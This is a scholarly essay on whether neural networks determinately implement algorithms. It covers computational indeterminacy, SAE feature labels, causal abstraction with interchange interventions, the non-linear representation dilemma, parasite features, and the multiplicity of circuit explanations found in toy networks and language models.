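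Under the proposal, we would describe a network's computation only by listing its weights and activations. That list is determinate, but two networks that start training from different random weights would then never compute the same thing, even if both sort their inputs. Shagrir's device has an obvious finest description because its gates distinguish exactly three ranges. A network's activations vary continuously, so the finest description of a layer is the activation that researchers were trying to break down.

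### Accepting both

Fresco and colleagues don't think indeterminacy needs to be resolved. On their view, there may be no fact about whether the gate computes AND or OR. They speculate that brains benefit from this by using one structure for several tasks. But a scientist who explains an animal's behaviour by saying that a neuron computes a particular function then also needs a reason for naming that function and not another that fits equally well.

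Their example is a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. We can describe its cell body as adding incoming signals or, if the signals are logarithms, as multiplying. The cell body's inputs and outputs fit both descriptions, so the evidence for choosing between them has to come from elsewhere, such as neighbouring structures. Fresco and colleagues also consider avoiding this choice for gates by saying that a gate computes "either AND or OR". That still predicts the gate's behaviour, but they think it ends the investigation too early.

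Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir are optimistic about the extra step. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, they argue that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out a computation.

For a network, accepting both seems right if different later parts use the same layer differently. Suppose one later part responds to blue whatever the shape, while another responds only to blue squares. Both "blue" and "blue square" would then describe something the network uses, and a researcher who chose only one would miss the other. But we can't infer this from the fact that both dictionaries reconstruct the layer, so we would have to study the later parts.

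### What makes an atom represent blue

Researchers usually name each of an SAE's atoms by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Calling an atom "blue" is a claim about its content, as Williams and colleagues' distinction between vehicle and content implies. If content decides which computation a network performs, perhaps we should choose the dictionary whose atoms have the right contents.

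Correlation with things in the world is not enough to make that choice. In the coloured-shapes example, the "blue" atom is active exactly when there is something blue, and the "blue square" atom exactly when there is a blue square. A three-level device can have the same problem if its voltage is low when a room is empty, middle when one person is in it, and high when it is crowded. Dividing the range at 2.5 volts then correlates perfectly with whether anyone is there, and dividing it at 5 volts correlates perfectly with whether the room is crowded.

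*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) summarises stricter conditions that Jacqueline Harding has proposed. A part $R$ represents a property $P$ in a given task if $R$ carries information about $P$, the system uses that information to perform the task, and $R$ can misrepresent $P$.

They illustrate the conditions with a task that shows two shapes and two faces. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. A natural algorithm checks whether the shapes match, then whether the faces have the same expression, then compares the results. The variable for the faces carries information about whether the expressions match, and the final answer depends on it. The variable can also misrepresent the expressions. If both faces are smiling and we force it to "different", the algorithm gives the wrong answer.

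Suppose an SAE atom is labelled "blue" in a network that sorts objects by colour. We can test the information condition by comparing the atom's strength with the colours of many objects. Testing whether the network uses the atom is harder, because the atom might track blue perfectly without affecting the answer.

We can test whether the network uses colour or shape by changing one property at a time. If replacing a blue square's activation with a blue circle's leaves the answer the same, but replacing it with a red square's changes the answer, then the network is using colour. Subtracting the "blue square" atom wouldn't show which property the network was using, because the atom carries information about both. The answer for blue squares would change even though shape has nothing to do with the task.

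### Which comes first, the content or the parts?

Using content to choose a decomposition is somewhat circular. On many theories, the content of an internal state depends on its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. But a part has a causal role only after we have divided the system into parts. Geiger and colleagues say that representational content depends on which algorithms a system implements, because the algorithm helps to pick out the causally relevant variables. If we then choose the algorithm by looking at content, each dictionary can supply the contents that support it, since one includes a part whose role is to indicate blue and the other a part whose role is to indicate blue squares.

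Shagrir noticed this danger in 2001. He rules out theories that define content by a state's role in the computation, because in his view content helps to determine what the computation is. He leaves open the possibility that content comes partly from causal links to objects outside the system.

Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, would reverse the order and use computation to help explain representation. To settle which computation a system performs, he appeals to its function, meaning what natural selection or a similar process selected it to do. He acknowledges that such functions have caused trouble for theories of content. A toad snaps its tongue at small dark moving spots, which in its habitat are usually insects and therefore food. The descriptions "detects spots", "detects insects" and "detects food" all fit the selection history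 of the toad's neural circuit equally well. Training a network presumably has the same limitation. If every blue object in the training data is square, then "detects blue" and "detects blue squares" fit the network's training history equally well.

The circularity may not be a problem, because we can start from the inputs and outputs, which Geiger and colleagues assume already have content. In the colour-sorting network, we know what the pictures show and what the answers mean. We can then propose a set of parts and their labels together and test the proposal with experiments. If changing the supposed "blue" part never affects how the network sorts blue objects, the proposal is wrong.

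But those experiments are causal tests, and we mainly use the labels to decide which ones to run. This is close to Egan's point about the robot arm. We could rely more on content to choose between computations if we had a theory of content that didn't depend on the causal role of the internal parts. Geiger and colleagues mention such a theory as one way to narrow down the possible computations, but they don't offer one.

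### Making room for mistakes

Harding's third condition raises a different difficulty. Suppose a network matches the algorithm for shapes and faces on every input except one pair of faces with different expressions. That pair puts the network into the state it is normally in when the expressions match, and it gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network got the answer wrong because it misrepresented the two faces as having the same expression.

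However, Geiger and colleagues point out that a slightly different algorithm could match the network on every input. Its variable would stand for something like "the expressions match, or it is that particular pair". The variable would then have the correct value for the odd pair, so the network wouldn't have misrepresented anything.

We can do this with any atom. The inputs it is active on always share some property, even if stating that property takes a long list. If an atom labeled "blue" is also active on a few purple squares, we can change the label to "blue, or one of these purple squares", and then the atom is never wrong. But on many philosophical theories, something counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent. To say that the atom wrongly indicates blue when it responds to a purple square, we have to prefer the simple label to the long one, even though the long one fits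 the atom's activity exactly.

Under the exact account, a researcher can still cause an error by setting the atom to the wrong value, and that might technically satisfy Harding's condition. But it wouldn't explain why the network gave a wrong answer when nobody was interfering with it, and explaining such answers is much of the reason for talking about misrepresentation.

Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons for preferring the simpler account. The larger system that contains the network might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the simple algorithm describes the behaviour that the corrections move the network towards. Simpler algorithms may also better predict what the network will do next. Geiger and colleagues don't say how much accuracy we should give up for simplicity, but there has to be some limit. The label "coloured" is arguably simpler than "blue",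 but under that label the atom would count as failing whenever the object was red or yellow.

A researcher who finds the "blue" atom active on a purple square can conclude that either the label or the network is wrong. Collecting more examples won't settle this, because the long label can be extended to cover each new exception. It would help to check whether the network then sorts the purple square with the blue objects, which the task defines as a mistake. Many language models provide less evidence of this kind, because much of their training scores only the prediction of the next word, and that prediction can be right even when an internal part is wrong about something.

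## Causal abstraction and the mappings it allows

One causal test is to change the supposed "blue" part of a network and watch how the network then sorts objects. The theory of causal abstraction turns such tests into a definition of implementation. A network implements an algorithm if changing any of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making a matching change inside the network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out a version of the theory in 2019 that later work on networks builds on, and Geiger and colleagues propose it as an answer to the philosophers' question about implementation. Whether a network meets the definition depends heavily on what counts as a matching change.

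### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one, which computes its value from the values of other variables. The earlier task with two shapes and two faces, which psychologists call hierarchical equality, gives a simple example. The model has four inputs, $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the shapes and $A_3$ and $A_4$ for the faces, each of which is 0 or 1. The other rules use the function XNOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ:

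$$B_1 = \text{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \qquad B_2 = \text{XNOR}(A_3, A_4), \qquad C = \text{XNOR}(B_1, B_2).$$

$B_1$ records whether the shapes match, $B_2$ records whether the faces match, and $C$ is the answer.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant value. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes this value from a run on a different input. The input whose run we change is the base, and the input we copy from is the source. Suppose the base is (1,0,1,1), so the shapes differ and the faces match. Then $B_1=0$, $B_2=1$ and the answer is 0, or no. In the source (0,0,0,1), the faces differ, so $B_2=0$. If we copy this value into the base run, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 0 and the answer becomes yes.

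### The same intervention in a network

Geiger and colleagues also give a small network for this task. It takes the same four inputs, here called $x_1$ to $x_4$, and has two layers of four neurons before its output $y$. The first layer computes

$$h^1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2,\;\; x_2-x_1,\;\; x_3-x_4,\;\; x_4-x_3).$$

If we call these four results $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the second layer computes

$$h^2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-c-d,\;\; c+d-a-b,\;\; a+b,\;\; c+d),$$

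and the output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(h^2_1 + h^2_2 - 0.99\,h^2_3 - 0.99\,h^2_4).$$

The coefficients in these formulas are the entries of the network's three weight matrices. (The paper prints the two weights of −0.99 without their minus signs, but the network only matches the circuit with them.)

The first two neurons of $h^1$ are both 0 if the shapes match, and one of them is 1 if the shapes differ. The other two neurons do the same for the faces. Let $p$ be 1 if the shapes differ and 0 if they match, and define $q$ the same way for the faces. The later layers then compute $y = \text{ReLU}(|p-q| - 0.99(p+q))$, which is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise.

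To match the network with the circuit, we assign the first two neurons of $h^1$ to $B_1$ and the other two to $B_2$. Each $B$ is 1 if its two neurons are equal. $C$ is 1 if $y$ is 0, and the second layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. The interchange intervention on $B_2$ then copies the last two neurons of $h^1$ from the source run:

| | $h^1$ | $h^2$ | $y$ | $B_1, B_2, C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
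| Base (1,0,1,1) | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,1,0) | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Source (0,0,0,1) | (0,0,0,1) | (0,1,0,1) | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Base after the intervention | (1,0,0,1) | (0,0,1,1) | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The last row agrees with the circuit, where the same intervention also changed the answer to yes.

The general condition is an equation. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the low-level system, here the network, and $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level algorithm. $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and Run gives the values of all the variables. A mapping $\tau$ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. We require

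$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. On the left, we change the network's neurons, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the change into "set $B_2$ to 0" and run the circuit. Both routes have to end in the same place.

The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if $\tau$ computes each variable's value from the values of its own group of neurons, and no two groups overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also allows a group for leftover neurons, which would include those in the second layer. Like Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions, this definition is hard to apply to features that share neurons.

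### Changing coordinates first

Geiger and other colleagues had earlier studied a network that learned hierarchical equality from examples. They found no groups of neurons that matched the circuit, but they found a match after rotating the activation space of a layer. This can happen if one neuron outputs $s+t$ and another outputs $s-t$, where $s$ depends only on the shapes and $t$ only on the faces. Each neuron depends on both variables, but half the sum of their outputs is $s$ and half the difference is $t$.

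Geiger and colleagues call a reversible change of coordinates like this a translation. They define implementation as abstraction under translation, which means that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network in the new coordinates. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations are permitted. These might be only rotations, all invertible linear functions, or every invertible function.

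In the new coordinates, an interchange intervention takes a form that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write essentially as

$$\hat{h} = \phi^{-1}\big((I-D)\,\phi(h^{\text{base}}) + D\,\phi(h^{\text{source}})\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the change of coordinates, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the coordinates assigned to one variable. We convert both activations, copy the selected coordinates from the source to the base, convert back, and run the rest of the network on the result.

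Researchers usually find $\phi$ with distributed alignment search. They keep the network's weights fixed and train $\phi$ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after interventions match the algorithm's. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesised algorithm. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats SAEs as another way to search for a causal abstraction, although SAEs are usually trained without interventions.

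### A circuit that should not count

Geiger and colleagues give an example that makes the definition look too broad. A second circuit has the same inputs and output as the XNOR circuit but different middle variables, $D_1$ and $D_2$. $D_1$ computes whether the shapes match, but no other variable uses the result. $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and $C$ copies $D_2$.

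We can translate this circuit into the original one by setting $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = \text{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$. The translation is reversible and gives the right values on every input, because we can work out whether the faces match from the final answer and whether the shapes match.

It also gives the right results under interventions. On the input (1,0,1,1), $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 0, which translates to $B_1=0$ and $B_2=1$. If we set $B_1$ to 1 and leave $B_2$ alone, translating back gives $D_1=1$ and $D_2=1$, so $C$ becomes 1, as it does in the original circuit. To make this intervention for all inputs at once, we hold $D_1$ at 1 and replace the rule for $D_2$ with one that compares only the faces.

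The second circuit does not seem to implement the first. No part of it checks the faces separately, and changing $D_1$ alone would not affect the answer. The intervention on "$B_1$" worked because the translation calculated the new answer and wrote it into $D_2$.

### Any algorithm on almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that translations can do this on a much larger scale. If $\phi$ may be any invertible function, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

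- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output, with no ties.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
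- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The small ReLU network fails the second assumption. Its first layer produces the same numbers for two squares as for two circles, so it cannot implement an algorithm that must store which shape came first. Larger networks seem to lose less information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the networks behind most language models) with random weights satisfy the assumption with probability 1. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models, though they seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

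The proof constructs $\phi$ one layer at a time. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for $B_1$, one for $B_2$ and a spare. Since the inputs are countable and have distinct activations, we can choose $\phi$ so that each coordinate alone uniquely identifies the input. The coordinate for $B_1$ then determines whether the shapes match, along with everything else about the input.

An interchange intervention that copies the coordinate for $B_2$ from the source leaves the base's code in one coordinate and the source's code in another, a mixture that no single input produces. The two codes determine $B_1$ for the base and $B_2$ for the source, and so the answer the algorithm would give. We then define $\phi^{-1}$ to send this mixture to an unused activation that makes the network give that answer. There are always enough such activations, because small changes to a suitable activation leave the output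 the same, so there are uncountably many suitable activations and only countably many mixtures.

The later layers never combine $B_1$ with $B_2$. They receive an activation that $\phi^{-1}$ has picked because it leads to the desired answer.

Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of the triviality arguments of Putnam and Searle. It also avoids the problem Chalmers raised, that the input-memory trick makes a system with several components grow impossibly fast. In the theorem, every coordinate holds a complete record of the input, but the system does not grow, because a real number can have infinitely many digits. Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so the counting argument does not strictly apply to actual networks. The theorem also does not guarantee that training could find the mapping.

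### Which mappings training can find

Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, using lists of four numbers as the objects. The network got more than 99% of the answers right. They then tried three kinds of mapping. The simplest selects groups of neurons without changing them. The linear mappings are rotations, possibly with a reflection. The non-linear mappings are reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be computed from their outputs.

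One of the two algorithms tested makes both comparisons separately, like the XNOR circuit, and the other makes only the first comparison separately. For both algorithms, grouping neurons generally gave the lowest accuracy, and linear mappings did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Non-linear mappings came close to 100% in every layer. Even when the network had random weights and could not do the task, the most complex mapping scored over 80% on the algorithm that makes both comparisons separately.

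A third algorithm stores the first object and makes all its comparisons in the last step. All three kinds of mapping scored about 50% on this algorithm, no better than guessing. The difficulty seems to have been in learning the mapping, since the same reversible network could exceed 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but stayed below about 55% when there were 1,280,000.

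The trained network's activations made this mapping hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest activations that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for those that disagreed on at least one. The activations still encoded the first object's identity, but in tiny differences that the network hardly used.

In the most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would use. Each input contains three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one other pair does too. The first algorithm works out "the first and middle pairs both match" and "the middle and last pairs both match", then checks whether either is true. The second works out "the middle pair matches" and "the first or last pair matches", then checks whether both are true. These are competing accounts with different intermediate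 steps but the same answers. The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate values in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's values there.

| Algorithm trained into the network | Algorithm tested | Accuracy with grouped neurons or linear mappings | Accuracy with non-linear mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | about 100% | close to 100% |
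| First | Second | about 75% | close to 100% |
| Second | Second | about 100% | about 100% |
| Second | First | about 65% | about 100% |

Linear mappings identify the right algorithm in both networks. Non-linear mappings erase the difference, although in this case we know there is one.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models that includes copies saved at many points in training. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other name.

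Only the two largest of the four models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Non-linear mappings could still align the algorithm with all four. They reached 100% on models with random weights, though they did somewhat worse on the two smaller models after training. These results go further than the proof, because the theorem does not cover models that cannot do the task. A model with random weights has no method for choosing the name, so the mapping must have learned one.

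That method depended on particular names. When the test used names that were not in the mapping's training data, no mapping worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear mappings still reached 100% and linear ones did fairly well.

Geiger and colleagues conclude from these experiments that the mappings are strikingly difficult to find. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object and for random language models with new names, but ordinary training found most of the other mappings. Many of the mappings it found should not exist if a high score means the network uses the algorithm.

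### What linear mappings might miss

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that a network uses, but if they allow any mapping, they will find variables that it doesn't use.

Linear mappings would misdescribe some networks. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, studied by Róbert Csordás and others, that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks represent each symbol with a direction, and the symbol's position with the size of the activation along that direction. If a symbol appears twice, both positions are stored along the same direction, and no rotation can separate them.

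It is less clear how often this happens in large language models. Some arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence of non-linear representation, but a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

The third layer of the hierarchical equality network shows why the dilemma is hard to escape. Linear mappings had trouble finding the two comparisons there, but non-linear ones found them easily. The network might store the comparisons in a non-linear form, or it might already have combined them into an answer, in which case the non-linear mapping has recovered something the network no longer uses. The distances between activations slightly favour the second explanation. In the third layer, activations with different answers were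 at least 0.09 apart on average, six times the smallest gap between activations that differed in a comparison. In the first layer, the ratio was only about two. So activations with the same answer but different comparisons were relatively closer together by the third layer, though the measurements varied a lot.

### Keeping mappings linear

One reply is to permit only linear mappings and accept the risk of missing something. One reason to do this is that the next layer usually starts by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so it can easily read anything stored along a direction. The experiment with three pairs also supports this restriction, since linear mappings identified the algorithm that each network used.

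However, linear mappings too can make a network appear to use variables it doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, but a linear mapping can make it look as if gender controls the verb.

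Let $g$ be the new neuron's activation, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and let $n$ be the activation along the direction that controls the verb, negative for singular and positive for plural. One invertible linear mapping uses the coordinates $u = g$ and $v = 2g - n$. If a sentence about a man has $g=-1$ and $n=-1$, then $u=-1$ and $v=-1$. We copy $u=1$ from a sentence about a woman and keep $v$. Converting back gives $g=1$ and $n = 2g - v = 3$, so the verb becomes plural. Under this mapping, copying gender information from a direction the model doesn't use changes the activation along a direction it does use.

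Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear mapping can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups that are tight enough and another direction controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Nobody would propose that as a real mechanism, but researchers had proposed the one in their second example. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might have a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 (carry) with its value in 18 + 11 (no carry) should change the answer from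 91 to 81.

The mapping found a variable that worked this way, which rotations alone had failed to do. But when the researchers removed its two dimensions from the model, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The small drop makes it unlikely that the model stores the carry in these dimensions, but it does not prove that they are unused, because models sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of mapping could also connect the carry to changes of amounts other than ten, which no method of addition requires.

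Plotting the model's output across the two dimensions gives another warning sign. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the inputs separate along one diagonal, but the output changes along the other.

Another option is to restrict the activations that an intervention can create. Grant and colleagues show that interventions often produce activations unlike any the network has on real inputs. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$, combining one coordinate from each of two points on its edge can give a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Sometimes this is harmless, because later layers ignore the difference. In other cases it activates pathways that the network does not normally use, and the intervention seems to confirm a mechanism that does not operate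 on real inputs. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by training $\phi$ to keep altered activations close to natural ones.

This restriction would not block the theorem. Any natural activation has uncountably many others close to it with the same output, and $\phi^{-1}$ could map all its mixtures to those. The restriction might not stop parasite features either, since the altered activation may be one the model reaches naturally from other inputs.

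### Charging for complexity

Researchers could instead allow any mapping but penalise complex ones. The idea comes from earlier work on probes, small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A complex probe can memorise the answers, so its success may reveal little about the network. Researchers tried checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring both in bits. Sutter and colleagues revisit this debate in their 2025 paper and say it was never settled.

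Their results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model suggest that complexity does measure something relevant. As the model learned the task with the two names, simpler mappings became enough to match it with the algorithm. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training. An eight-layer reversible network scored close to 100% at every stage, even before training, but mappings with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and linear mappings came close only at the end.

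But a penalty for complexity requires a rule for how much accuracy must improve to justify a more complex mapping. If adding two layers to a mapping raises its accuracy from 90% to 98%, the theory doesn't determine whether the gain justifies the extra layers. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear representation in the Pythia models because the linear scores follow the model's own performance, but cannot justify this formally. A penalty would also do little to exclude parasite features, because they need only a very simple mapping.

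*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its score for causal consistency has the same weakness, and lists partial safeguards. Each part of the system may belong to only one variable, a separate test penalises mappings that ignore real causal influences, and some interventions change several variables at once. The theorem's mappings would pass the first and last safeguards, because every variable has its own coordinate and the construction covers simultaneous interventions.

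### Implementing without explaining

Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition. They think the theorem's mappings let us control a system and answer questions about what would happen if something changed, as a causal account should. The interventions are also modular, meaning we can change one variable and leave the others as they were. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we only wanted to understand one network's behaviour on a fixed set of inputs.

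They deny that every implementation is a good explanation. The rewired circuit does implement the XNOR algorithm, but we might not want to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the faces match. We usually want an explanation to apply to inputs we haven't tested, or to the same network after more training, and a mapping unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help with either. Schweizer similarly accepted that Putnam's rock computes, and placed restrictions on explanation instead.

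A mapping that meets the permissive definition gives us rather weak control over the network. To construct the theorem's mapping, we need to know in advance which activations lead to which outputs, and which output the algorithm would give for every mixture. Someone who knew all that could control the network without mentioning the algorithm's variables. Similarly, the high scores on random language models show that a mapping can steer a model towards the right name, not that the model had a way of finding it.

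Geiger and colleagues can agree with this, since they would not call such a mapping explanatory. But on their position, both networks trained on the three-pair task implement both algorithms if mappings are unrestricted. A researcher would then need evidence other than an interchange score to show that only one of the networks computes "the middle pair matches" as a separate step.

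## Rival explanations counted in small networks

Almost any algorithm can fit a network if there are no restrictions on how the two are mapped to each other. Rival explanations also fit under much stricter rules, where each variable of the algorithm must correspond to particular neurons and each of its values to a range of activations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test each one.

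### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues sort existing methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute. In "what-then-where", they pick an algorithm and then look for neurons that could represent the algorithm's variables.

Méloux and colleagues test a circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running the circuit on its own. They count the circuit as perfect if all its answers are correct. They then interpret its neurons one layer at a time, looking for a threshold that divides each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron acts as a logic gate on the previous layer. When they test an algorithm, they require perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

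Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes exclusive OR (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 perfect mappings in total, even after the researchers discarded any mapping that a larger one contained.

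When the search was repeated on many networks, the median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first totals are undercounts, because the search skipped the densest circuits and did not allow several neurons to share a gate.

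Networks had fewer explanations when they had to learn several gates at once, at least up to four, presumably because they had less spare capacity. More thorough training reduced the number only slightly, and even networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate had several explanations. So the extra explanations seem to come mostly from tests that accept too much, and not from anything peculiar to trained networks.

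### How many of them are rivals

Méloux and colleagues set out to count incompatible explanations and ignored simple swaps of 0 and 1 when they interpreted circuits, but their count still included many duplicates. For another XOR network of the same size, they list all 24 interpretations of one circuit with two neurons in each hidden layer.

In half of these interpretations, one first-layer neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and the other computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). NOR is never 1 when NAND is 0, so the next layer never receives that combination. Two gates that differ only on the missing combination behave identically on every real input, but the list treats them as different. If we count such gates as one and describe each second-layer neuron by what it computes from the original inputs, three accounts remain:

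| One second-layer neuron | The other | How the output follows | Interpretations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNOR | NAND | opposite of the XNOR neuron | 8 |
| XNOR | XOR | same as the XOR neuron | 8 |
| AND | XOR | same as the XOR neuron | 8 |

Each row includes the other half of the list, where the first-layer neurons exchange NAND and NOR.

Even these differences depend on where we put the thresholds. Each of the four hidden neurons has three separate activation levels, one for each possible number of 1s in the input. A threshold between the lower two levels gives a different gate from one between the upper two, as in Shagrir's three-level device. We could avoid choosing a threshold by reporting all three levels, as Dewhurst recommends for voltages.

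The algorithm-first search has duplicates too. Four formulas fit this network perfectly, but two of them, "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is false that both are 1 or neither is", are relabellings of each other because they use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The search also found two different neurons that could each stand for "at least one input is 1". If both neurons carry the information, an account that mentions only one is incomplete rather than wrong, though Méloux and colleagues count the two accounts as incompatible explanations.

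The published totals therefore overstate the number of true rivals, probably by a lot, though nobody has checked all 45,543 interpretations this way. The tests still don't single out one answer. Sutter and colleagues' networks with three pairs of objects are a clearer example of rival explanations, because the two algorithms have different intermediate steps and the researchers knew which one each network used.

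### Choosing the smallest circuit

Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A or only B gives the right output. If we prefer smaller circuits, these two tie, and we reject the correct circuit, which contains both nodes. Interventions on single nodes rule out the smaller circuits. If we set A to 0 when the input is 1, the real system still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way.

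### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its layers had 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, and they searched only the last four layers for circuits. They found 3,209 perfect circuits there, so the whole network has at least as many if its earlier layers contain any. The part they searched is as small as the XOR networks, so the result is better evidence about the effect of realistic data than about the effect of network size.

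Other researchers have since looked at language models, where nobody can list every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete a sentence with the right one of two names, a task called indirect object identification. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges, the connections between the model's components. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with just three edges, and they still found good circuits when they ruled out any one of the three.

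These circuits only had to score one name higher than the other, which is much easier than reproducing GPT-2's full output. Choosing which of about 32,000 edges to keep is also a kind of training, so the search may find parts of GPT-2 that can do the task when everything else is turned off, even if GPT-2 doesn't normally rely on them.

Circuits with different edges can also belong to one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The task was to copy a repeated sequence, so a model that has seen A B C D should continue a later A B C with D. The circuits differed in their edges, but edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared across most of the word-frequency groups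 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers then trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference, which makes it less likely that the tests missed a real difference in the Pythia models.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports the opposite for GPT-2. He kept the name task fixed and varied the settings of the circuit search, such as how to ablate an edge and score a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, and the most common conclusions contradicted each other about whether early or late layers contribute more. Pairs also behaved differently about 40% of the time, hardly better than chance. But circuits that disagree so often can't all reproduce GPT-2's answers, so many would fail the test that Méloux and colleagues applied. Mahale's result is good evidence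 that the search is unreliable, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many equally valid explanations.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) counted exhaustively in language models by limiting the search to 12 neurons at a time. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with Simba as the intermediate step and Scar as the answer. Yavuz changed the answer to the intermediate step by overwriting neurons, and tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In three small models, among the questions where overwriting the whole group changed the answer, overwriting either of two subsets with no neuron in common also changed it in 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 cases. These subsets aren't rivals, since both can affect the answer, but they show that changing an answer by overwriting some neurons doesn't prove that those neurons are the whole mechanism.

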